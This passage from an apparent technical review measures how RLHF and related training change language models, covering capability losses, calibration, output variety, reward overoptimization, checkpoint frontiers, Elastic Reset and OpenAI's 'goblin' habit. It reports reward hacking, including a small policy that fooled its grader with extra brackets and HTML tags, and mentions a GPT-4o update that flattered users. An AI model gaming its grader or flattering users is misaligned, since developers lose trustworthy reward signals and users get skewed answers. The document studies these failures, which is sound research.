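If RLHF improves results only when the prompt contains no worked examples, it has probably made the model better at identifying the task, which the examples would otherwise demonstrate. That helps people who type plain questions, but it doesn't mean that the model has gained knowledge.

### Recent measurements

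Zhu and colleagues report scores before and after each stage of a more recent kind of training. They finetuned two instruction-following models on long worked solutions to maths problems, then trained them with a variant of GRPO on further maths problems. Each cell gives the score before training, after supervised finetuning and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
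| AIME 2024 (maths) | 11.3 → 22.1 → 27.4 | 4.0 → 10.6 → 14.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.4 → 32.9 → 39.4 | 24.6 → 19.4 → 31.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 55.0 → 59.0 → 62.6 | 43.7 → 50.3 → 54.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.1 → 63.1 → 61.9 | 55.1 → 67.1 → 64.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.9 → 54.4 → 53.9 | 78.1 → 33.5 → 31.9 |

Reasoning in other subjects improved along with maths, but the ability to follow instructions collapsed. Nearly all of that loss came from supervised finetuning. The reinforcement learning stage cost only 0.5 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Llama, which agrees with the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that GRPO barely changes benchmark scores. But it didn't repair the damage either. (Qwen's average over all seven tests outside maths was 59.9 both before and after, which gives no hint of the 20 points lost on IFEval.)

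A form of supervised finetuning that limits how far each update can move the model kept Qwen's IFEval score at 73.0, with slightly smaller gains in maths, so most of the loss was avoidable. Some of the loss may also come from the limit on reply length. Zhu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens for IFEval replies, compared with 10,240 for other tests, and a model that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes answering.

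Llama's GPQA score points to a similar problem. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and the model did no better than that before finetuning. The test therefore can't show whether the model lost knowledge. Its score then fell to 19.4%, well below chance, probably because some replies contained no usable answer.

Sun and colleagues measured the effects of safety training on the same two models. They used supervised finetuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.1% for Qwen and from 71.1% to 69.0% for Llama. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 64.3% to 51.9% for Qwen and from 67.3% to 43.3% for Llama. Instruction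 following therefore seems worth including in any set of tests, since it fell sharply under two quite different kinds of training.

On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, Qwen fell from 3.3% to 0.5%. This tax is less than 3 points, but the model lost about five sixths of its correct answers, so the relative loss is worth reporting when scores start low. The drop may come from refusals rather than forgotten facts, because safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and declining more questions lowers its score. Sun and colleagues name refusals among the possible causes of the tax in general. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would distinguish refusing from forgetting.

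*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scores three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight skills. After GRPO, Qwen3-4B's overall average was unchanged at 7.35, but its reasoning score fell from 7.15 to 6.40. It is hard to know whether that drop is real. Every skill score is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be if each were the average of 20 whole-number ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 3 points, such an average has a standard error of nearly 0.7, almost as large as the drop.

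The evidence is stronger for SmolLM-3B, whose coding score fell from 4.75 to between 3.70 and 4.10 under five of the six training methods. But the five drops are not independent, because they share a single "before" score. If that score was unusually high by chance, all five methods would look harmful. Repeating the measurement of the starting model takes little work and improves every comparison that uses it.

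### Calibration

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by probability and compare each group's average probability with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

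Suppose a model gives half its answers a probability of 0.9 and gets 90% of them right, and gives the other half a probability of 0.5 and gets 50% of them right. Its accuracy is 70% and its calibration error is zero. If training leaves every answer the same but raises all the probabilities to 0.95, accuracy is still 70%, but the calibration error is 0.25. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this change, even though a user can no longer tell from the probabilities which answers to double-check.

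OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, but its calibration became significantly worse. Before RLHF, the model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right.

This is to be expected, because pretraining and a reward for correct answers favour different probabilities. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If, among questions that look alike to the model, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, then probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 minimise this loss. A loss with this property is called proper. Under a reward for correct answers, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60% of the time.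 Maximising the reward therefore means giving A a probability of 1, even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

A KL penalty reduces the effect but does not remove it. If the starting model is perfectly calibrated on these questions and β is 0.1, the odds of A at the optimum are (0.6/0.4) × exp(0.2/0.1), or about 11 to 1. The policy gives A a probability of 0.92, although A is right only 60% of the time.

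*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained and supervised-finetuned versions, both trained with proper losses, were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This supports the explanation, but the test compared only one model of each kind, and DPO isn't reinforcement learning.

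Calibration also varies a lot between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time. A developer should therefore compare a policy with its own starting model on the same questions. Measuring calibration this way requires a fixed list of options and the model's probability for each. For free-form answers, a developer can ask each question many times, group the replies by meaning, and treat the share in the largest group as the model's confidence.

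### Variety and performance on new inputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether RLHF makes models' outputs less varied and whether it helps models with unfamiliar inputs. The study compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models after supervised finetuning and after RLHF with a KL penalty of 0.05. One pair was trained to summarise Reddit posts and another to follow instructions.

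The summarisers were tested on new inputs using news articles, and the instruction followers using requests from other datasets, including some with several steps that built on each other. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer. RLHF beat supervised finetuning on both familiar and new inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less like the training data, so the ability that the reward targeted carried over well.

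For variety, they sampled 16 replies to each of 500 inputs at temperature 1 and applied three measures to each set of 16:

- the number of distinct word sequences, from one to five words long, with a correction for reply length
- the average difference in meaning between replies, according to a model that turns sentences into vectors
- how often sentences from different replies contradict each other instead of implying each other.

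They also took one reply to each of the 500 inputs and measured how varied those replies were. The two results can differ. A model that always gives the same summary of a given post, but a different one for each post, has no variety within an input but a lot across inputs.

RLHF substantially reduced the variety among responses to the same input. Variety across responses to different inputs fell less, and only on some measures, but the drop suggests that the model had begun to write similarly whatever the request. Kirk and colleagues see a trade-off between variety and performance on new inputs, and leave open whether it is unavoidable or a defect of current methods.

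Like entropy, these measures can fall simply because a model stops producing bad replies. A developer who wants to know whether good replies have become more alike could filter out the bad ones before measuring. Measuring after each stage of training also helps. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised finetuning and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of complete replies.

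### Lost or suppressed abilities

A lower score can mean that an ability is lost or only suppressed. Askell and colleagues' programming result is a clear case of suppression, because their prompt did not change the weights. The small models could still write the better programs and would do so again without the prompt.

The usual test for whether finetuning has removed an ability is to add worked examples to the prompt. The InstructGPT results on DROP for the 175-billion-parameter models show how this test works and how it can mislead.

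| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| Supervised finetuning | 15.8 | 35.9 |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 13.1 | 27.8 |

Supervised finetuning appeared to lower the score by 12 points, but the loss disappeared when the prompt included examples. The model could still do the task, and had probably stopped giving the kind of short answers the scoring required. For the RLHF model, examples reduced the loss only by about half, from 14.5 points to 7.5.

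With examples, the RLHF model scored 27.8, slightly more than GPT-3 without them. This doesn't show a full recovery, because the examples improved GPT-3's score too. The fair comparison gives both models the same examples and measures whether the tax shrinks.

Examples reduced the tax on French translation only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4, so the RLHF model probably understood the task and still did it worse. It may have known less French, but it may instead have translated more freely, which BLEU penalises, or RLHF may have made it less inclined to copy the style of the examples.

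Brief retraining is a stronger test. The developer finetunes the policy on a few examples of the missing ability and measures how quickly the score returns. Recovery is hard to separate from new learning, but for factual knowledge the developer can do so by retraining and testing on unrelated facts. If a model relearns to answer 100 questions about rivers and can then answer questions about composers that it had been getting wrong, it must already have had the facts about composers, since the retraining didn't contain them.

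Retraining examples for a skill such as arithmetic could teach part of the skill itself, so the test needs a control. One option is to train a similar model that never had the skill on the same examples and compare how fast it and the policy improve. The starting model should also get the same retraining, because if its score rises by 5 points too, a 5-point rise in the policy's score is not evidence of recovery.

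Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* cites studies on both sides. Some attribute forgetting to "representational routing failures", in which the model still has the knowledge but fails to direct a prompt to it. Others attribute it to new training overwriting the weights that stored the ability. Fast recovery would favour the routing explanation. Slow recovery is harder to interpret, because a poor learning rate or too few examples could also cause it.

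## Judging a training run by reward and drift together

After measuring KL divergence, fluency and lost abilities, a developer still has to decide which checkpoint to keep or which of two training methods to use. Deciding by one number, such as the final reward or an average benchmark score, can lead to the wrong choice if the reward model is wrong, if gains on some tests cancel losses on others, or if the result depends on when training stopped.

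### Rising reward, falling quality

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model for Reddit summaries before it stopped being useful. They trained policies with PPO at different KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far away, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. For the most heavily optimised policies, the predictions and the labellers' preferences were negatively correlated.

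Automatic measures also became less reliable on the trained models' text. ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, which is chance level, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time.

Tracking true quality through a whole run takes a lot of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the humans with a model:

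1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model.
2. The gold model picked the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for testing.
4. They trained a policy against a small reward model and scored its replies with both models.

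The gold model is usually much larger than the reward model used for training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

As training went on, the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen, using a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The example uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the starting model and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. With 10 samples, the reply it kept was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small model and 0.48 with the gold model. With 100 samples, it kept a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the small model and −0.34 with the gold model.

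With 30,000 samples, the winner was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so it is imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

In mathematics, researchers can check true quality directly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen models on school maths problems. Another small model, which was given the correct answer, graded each response from 1 to 5. Without a KL penalty or other restraint, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy still fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, it rose to 55.5%. In a similar run with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the grader's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked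 early, and the policy began writing extra brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the grader.

### A formula for the peak

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold reward during reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the policy-first KL from the starting model, then

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains from moving away from the starting model, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into that gain.

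The peak is where the slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that distance, the gain is β times d. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.5, or a KL of 20 nats, and the gain is 0.90. Suppose also that the training reward is 0.6d, since Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grows roughly linearly with d.

| KL in nats | d | Training reward | Gold reward |
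|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.68 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.24 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.00 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 8.49 | −0.42 |

Between 20 and 100 nats, the training reward more than doubles while more than half of the true gain disappears. By 200 nats, the policy is worse than the starting model.

The curve has the same shape relative to its peak for any positive α and β. At c times the peak distance, the gain is c(1 − log c) times the peak gain. Half the peak's KL gives 95% of the peak gain, and twice the peak's KL gives 92%. So if the formula holds, stopping well before the peak gives up very little reward and avoids a lot of drift.

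The formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. A developer also can't use it to predict where a new run will peak, because α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a higher KL. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

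More preference data also moves the peak to a higher KL, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the possible gain grows at most with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL.

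They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and the logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart there. The square root of the number of comparisons explained only 80%. These experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, without training a policy, so the number of nats may not apply to PPO.

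Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how strongly two different methods have optimised a reward. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar gold reward. The KL of best-of-n is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats for a thousand samples. A KL limit that works for one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

### Averages that hide losses

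Suppose a developer runs four tests before and after training.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Programming | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Following instructions | 75 | 63 | −12 |
| Translation | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The average score hasn't changed, but the model has become much worse at following instructions. Similarly, the average for Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model didn't show its drop on IFEval.

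Error bars can make the average more misleading. If each change has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average change is only 0.75. A result of 0 ± 0.75 looks like good evidence that nothing changed, even though the two losses are four and eight standard errors.

The average also depends on which tests the developer included. Adding a second maths test with the same 12-point gain would raise the average change to +2.4, and leaving out translation would raise it to +2. Weighting the tests by how people use the model seems more sensible than weighting them equally. If 60% of requests depend mainly on following instructions, 20% on programming and 10% each on maths and translation, the weighted change is −5.4 points.

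Averages can also hide losses within a single benchmark. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths and divided the test questions into five groups by how well the starting model did on that type of question. With no restraint on the policy, accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four. The changes are small and the paper gives no error bars for them, but they fit its explanation that training came to focus on easy questions.

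It is better to publish every score and to fix the tests and weights before training starts. The largest single drop is worth reporting, but it needs a stricter standard of evidence, because with 20 independent tests and no real change, the worst result will on average be nearly two standard errors below zero. Even a full table covers only the problems someone thought to test for, as OpenAI learned from a GPT-4o update that passed its tests and then flattered users.

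### When training stopped

In the competition maths run, all five groups scored higher at step 1,000 than before training, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss the decline after step 250.

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that final scores are a poor way to compare training methods, because the length of a run is mostly arbitrary. Models trained by reinforcement learning do not settle at a final reward. Developers stop training before the drift becomes unacceptable, and how much drift is acceptable depends on the use.

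For example, suppose that after 1,000 steps one method has a reward of 2.0 and a drift of 10, and a slower method has a reward of 1.5 and a drift of 4. The slower method may be better, or it may have drifted less only because its reward has risen less. If it reaches a reward of 2.0 after 2,000 steps with a drift of 7, it is the better method at that reward, but if its drift is 13, it is worse.

How large a benefit looks can also depend on when the run stops. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared its reward model with several others in PPO runs of 3,000 steps. The policy eventually over-optimised all of them, but later with the new reward model. A comparison made before over-optimisation began in any run would show less of this advantage, and one made long after it had begun in all of them could give a different result again.

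### Drawing a reward-drift frontier

Noukhovitch and colleagues propose comparing methods by the least drift each one achieves at every level of reward. They call the plot a Pareto frontier graph, and it extends a similar plot by Ziegler and colleagues. A developer can draw one as follows:

1. Choose a measure of reward and a measure of drift before training, and a set of prompts that training won't use.
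2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals and measure both quantities for each.
3. Plot each checkpoint as a point, with reward on the horizontal axis and drift on the vertical axis.
4. Remove any checkpoint if another has at least as much reward and no more drift, and is strictly better on one of the two.
5. Join the remaining points, and repeat with other random seeds to see how much the curve varies.

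Suppose one run produces these five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Reward | Drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 | Keep |
| 2 | 1.6 | 5 | Keep |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7 | Remove, since checkpoint 2 is better on both |
| 4 | 2.1 | 9 | Keep |
| 5 | 2.0 | 14 | Remove, since checkpoint 4 is better on both |

Judged by its final checkpoint, this run has a reward of 2.0 and a drift of 14. But a developer could have used checkpoint 4, which has slightly more reward and much less drift. If another method reaches a reward of 1.6 with a drift of 4 and a reward of 2.1 with a drift of 8, it is better at both levels. The two curves may also cross, and then the choice depends on how much reward the developer needs. (Comparing checkpoints with equal performance is useful for studying reasoning text too.)

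Choosing the best checkpoints from noisy measurements makes a method look better than it is, and a method with more checkpoints or more tuning has more chances of a lucky measurement. To reduce this problem, a developer can give each method the same number of checkpoints and the same amount of tuning, then measure the selected checkpoints again on fresh prompts.

The frontier also depends on how drift is measured. In the picture-captioning experiment of Lazaridou and colleagues, measuring drift by fluency would have made the KL penalty look much more effective than measuring it by people's choices. Developers therefore have reason to draw several frontiers, including one for any ability they particularly want to keep.

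### The best possible frontier

A frontier can show that one method beats another, but both may be far from what is possible. When drift is measured by KL, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the limit before any training, using only replies from the starting model.

Their method relies on the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which rearranges to r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, where Z is the same for every reply. Averaging r over the optimal policy's replies and subtracting its average over the starting model's replies gives

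gain in reward = β ( KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) )

So the largest possible gain depends on the KL in both directions.

To estimate the frontier, they sample replies from the starting model, score them, and weight each one by exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model has four equally likely replies, with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The weights are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, and they raise the average reward from 1 to 1.46. The KL is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average weight, which comes to 0.22 nats. No policy within 0.22 nats of this starting model can raise the average reward by more than 0.46. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives the rest of the frontier. In practice, fewer than a thousand replies per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β required more.

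Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with policies trained to summarise Reddit posts and to answer harmful requests safely. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well below the limit at every KL tested, even after extensive tuning. Best-of-n came close to it, but at the high end of the KL range it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed model.

Training methods clearly have room to improve, at least by this measure. But the limit applies to the score from the reward model used in training. If that reward model is flawed, a policy can reach the limit even though it has drifted far past the point where true quality peaks.

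### How Elastic Reset works

Noukhovitch and colleagues used their frontier to test their own training method, Elastic Reset, which periodically moves the policy part of the way back towards the starting model and then resumes training. It uses the policy θ, a frozen copy of the starting model, θ₀, and a running average of the policy's weights, θ̄, initialized to θ₀.

1. Train the policy with an ordinary method such as PPO.
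2. After each training step, move the average slightly towards the policy: θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ, where η is a number just below 1.
3. After a fixed number of steps, replace the policy with the average: θ ← θ̄.
4. Replace the average with the starting model: θ̄ ← θ₀. Then go back to the first step.

PPO's second network, which predicts the reward, keeps its weights when the policy is reset, which helps the policy regain its reward quickly. The last step prevents the average from drifting further as training goes on. Averaging and copying weights take little extra computation, and the average can be kept in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU.

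The published settings are hard to reconcile with this description. After n averaging steps, the starting model's share of the average is ηⁿ. On the film-review task below, η was 0.995 and there were about 22,000 updates between resets. If the average moved after every update, the starting model's share would be practically zero by the first reset, and the reset would undo only the last few hundred updates. Initializing the average from the starting model would also make no difference, yet the researchers found that it did. They may therefore have averaged less often. Anyone who reimplements the method should check how much of the starting model is left in the average, rather than only copying η.

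### Elastic Reset's results

The first test was the translation game of Lee and colleagues. The task score is BLEU for the final German, and the drift measure is BLEU for the intermediate English message. Noukhovitch and colleagues used newer, transformer-based models, so their scores are not comparable with the original experiment's. The table gives means and standard errors over five runs.

| Method | English (drift) | German (task) |
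|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 36.3 ± 0.1 | 30.8 ± 0.2 |
| REINFORCE | 29.6 ± 0.3 | 33.2 ± 0.3 |
| REINFORCE with KL penalty | 30.8 ± 0.4 | 33.2 ± 0.2 |
| REINFORCE with multitask training | 35.2 ± 1.0 | 32.2 ± 0.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 0.1 |

In multitask training, the first model also kept training on ordinary French-to-English translation. Elastic Reset ended with English as good as the frozen model's and German almost as good as the best result. Its advantage over REINFORCE was far larger than the error bars. It scored 0.7 points higher than multitask training in German (about twice the standard error of the difference) and 1.1 points higher in English (about one standard error).

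The runs lasted 50,000 updates, with resets after 23,000 and 46,000, so the final scores were measured only 4,000 updates after a reset, when drift should still be low. The frontier is better evidence because it uses checkpoints from the whole run. Elastic Reset was ahead on the frontier at every task score it reached.

The second test used a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model to complete film reviews from IMDB. A sentiment classifier gave higher rewards for more positive reviews, and perplexity on human-written reviews measured drift. NLPO is a variant of PPO that restricts the policy to tokens that are likely under an older copy of it.

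| Method | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.489 ± 0.01 | 32.45 ± 0.13 |
| PPO | 0.596 ± 0.02 | 33.45 ± 0.40 |
| NLPO | 0.558 ± 0.06 | 33.12 ± 0.74 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 ± 0.02 | 33.32 ± 0.23 |

These final scores don't show that Elastic Reset is better than PPO. The perplexities differ by 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.46, and the difference in sentiment is also smaller than its standard error. Drift was small for every method, since even PPO's rise in perplexity amounts to only 0.03 nats per token. This time, training ended after 50 epochs, one epoch before a third reset was due, so drift had time to build up again.

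Elastic Reset again had a clearly better frontier at all levels of reward. In further runs, the researchers tested two variants. Resetting the policy straight to the starting model worked better at high rewards, while resetting it to an average that was never itself reset worked better at low rewards. The full method beat both. Even without a KL penalty, it matched PPO's best result with a KL penalty. But the researchers plotted Elastic Reset after every epoch to make the resets visible. If they plotted PPO less often, Elastic Reset had more chances to produce a good point.

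The third test, called StackLLaMA, was the run on technical questions in which PPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's programming score.

| Model | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts | Gain in reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.0% | 12.7% | 0 | 4.43 |
| PPO | 7.8% | 10.7% | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 4.62 |
| Elastic Reset | 11.0% | 13.0% | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 4.57 |

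Elastic Reset kept the programming score at 11.0% and gained at least as much reward. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 3.2-point difference between the two methods has a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the scores as independent. The error bars on the reward come from scoring the models with three reward models, and do not measure how much the result would vary between training runs. On the frontier, which used KL to measure drift, Elastic Reset matched PPO or did slightly worse at low rewards, and did much better at high ones.

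### Limits of the evidence

The largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to it. They chose the reset times by hand, based on when the model seemed to be overfitting. That may not be a serious problem, because changing how often they reset hardly affected the frontier on the film-review task.

A more serious problem is how Noukhovitch and colleagues measured reward. In the film-review test, the same classifier both trained and judged the policy. In StackLLaMA, two of the three judges were new reward models that differed from the original only in their random seed. Reward models trained on the same data can share mistakes, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more of these models removes only the mistakes the models don't share. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that a gold reward model would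 have been better, but say no open benchmark had one.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the training reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward. For the gold reward, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. A frontier drawn with the training reward would therefore have shown a false improvement. Part of Elastic Reset's lead on the film-review frontier could be false in the same way, but the translation result cannot be, because it compares the output with human translations.

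### Has later work confirmed the ranking?

The closest to a confirmation comes from Ackermann and colleagues, whose team includes Noukhovitch. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. But they tested a different kind of reset. Elastic Reset moves the policy back towards its starting point, whereas their method replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current policy, which allows the policy to move further from that starting point.

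For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, reference resets gave a higher gold reward at a given KL than any fixed penalty tested. They also raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. That share rose by 8 and 16 points for two of the three other models and barely changed for the third. In theory, repeated reference resets lead to the same optimal policy as a weaker penalty from the original starting model. But weaker penalties didn't match the result in practice, so the path training takes seems to matter too.

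The results were less clear on a broader set of instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared the replies with reference answers. The table gives the share of replies it preferred to the reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also compares methods by gold reward and KL. Tuning the KL penalty improved PPO but did not match the paper's own method, which retrains the reward model between rounds and measures the KL penalty against the previous round's policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average as its reference and reports gains over GRPO. It notes that Elastic Reset keeps a similar average but doesn't use it as the reference.

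These studies support the broader claim that a fixed KL penalty often doesn't give the best trade-off between reward and drift. They don't establish whether Elastic Reset beats PPO, because their main comparisons don't include Elastic Reset. A direct test would train both methods against the same reward model, repeat each run several times, and plot gold reward against a measure of drift other than KL.

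## Finding changed habits in deployed models

A reward-drift frontier covers only the kinds of drift that a developer has chosen to measure. Once a model is public, it answers far more people, on far more subjects, than any test set covers, and users notice habits that nobody thought to test for. A developer can then work backwards from the complaints to the part of training that caused them:

1. Collect complaints from users and staff, and turn each one into a feature that a program can count, such as a word or a type of sentence.
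2. Count the feature in every release, per reply or per million words, on similar prompts.
3. Split the counts by context, such as the product, the topic or the instructions the model received.
4. Take replies to the same prompt with and without the feature, and check whether any reward used in training gives higher scores to the replies that have it.
5. Search the finetuning data for the feature, then remove the suspected cause and train again to see whether the habit goes away.

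### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI went through most of these steps after its models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began when users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

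OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It has not published how common the words were to begin with, so the percentage rise is hard to interpret. If "goblin" used to appear in 1 of every 10,000 replies, a 175% rise would take it to 2.75. In a test of 10,000 prompts, a developer would expect about one reply with "goblin" from the old model and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a million replies, the counts would be about 100 and 275, and the rise would be obvious. A habit this rare can therefore go undetected in tests before launch and still show up clearly in real traffic.

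Real traffic has its own problem, which is that users change too. If a game about goblins became popular, mentions would rise without any change in the model. Splitting the counts by context helps here. After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of replies and 66.7% of goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per reply, compared with the rate in all other replies, was

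(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 = 78

On average, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did. If a popular game had caused the mentions, they would probably have been spread more evenly between Nerdy and other replies.

This still doesn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy personality relied on a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to use language playfully. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

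To check the training itself, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets, not the size of the bonus. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the bonus or the number of datasets. The number of datasets matters because 76.2% could be 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210. If the reward were equally likely to favor either side in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would happen about once in 75 audits, while 160 or more out of 210 would practically never happen.

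Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the topic as an explanation, but a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. The reward may have favoured playfulness in general, and goblins came with it. A developer could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in a few hundred replies and scoring them again. If the scores fell, the word itself was raising them. The word would spread either way, but the remedy might differ. If the reward favours playfulness, removing creature words from the training data would do little to change that, and the same reward could produce a different verbal habit.

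### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from replies without it. To find out why, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

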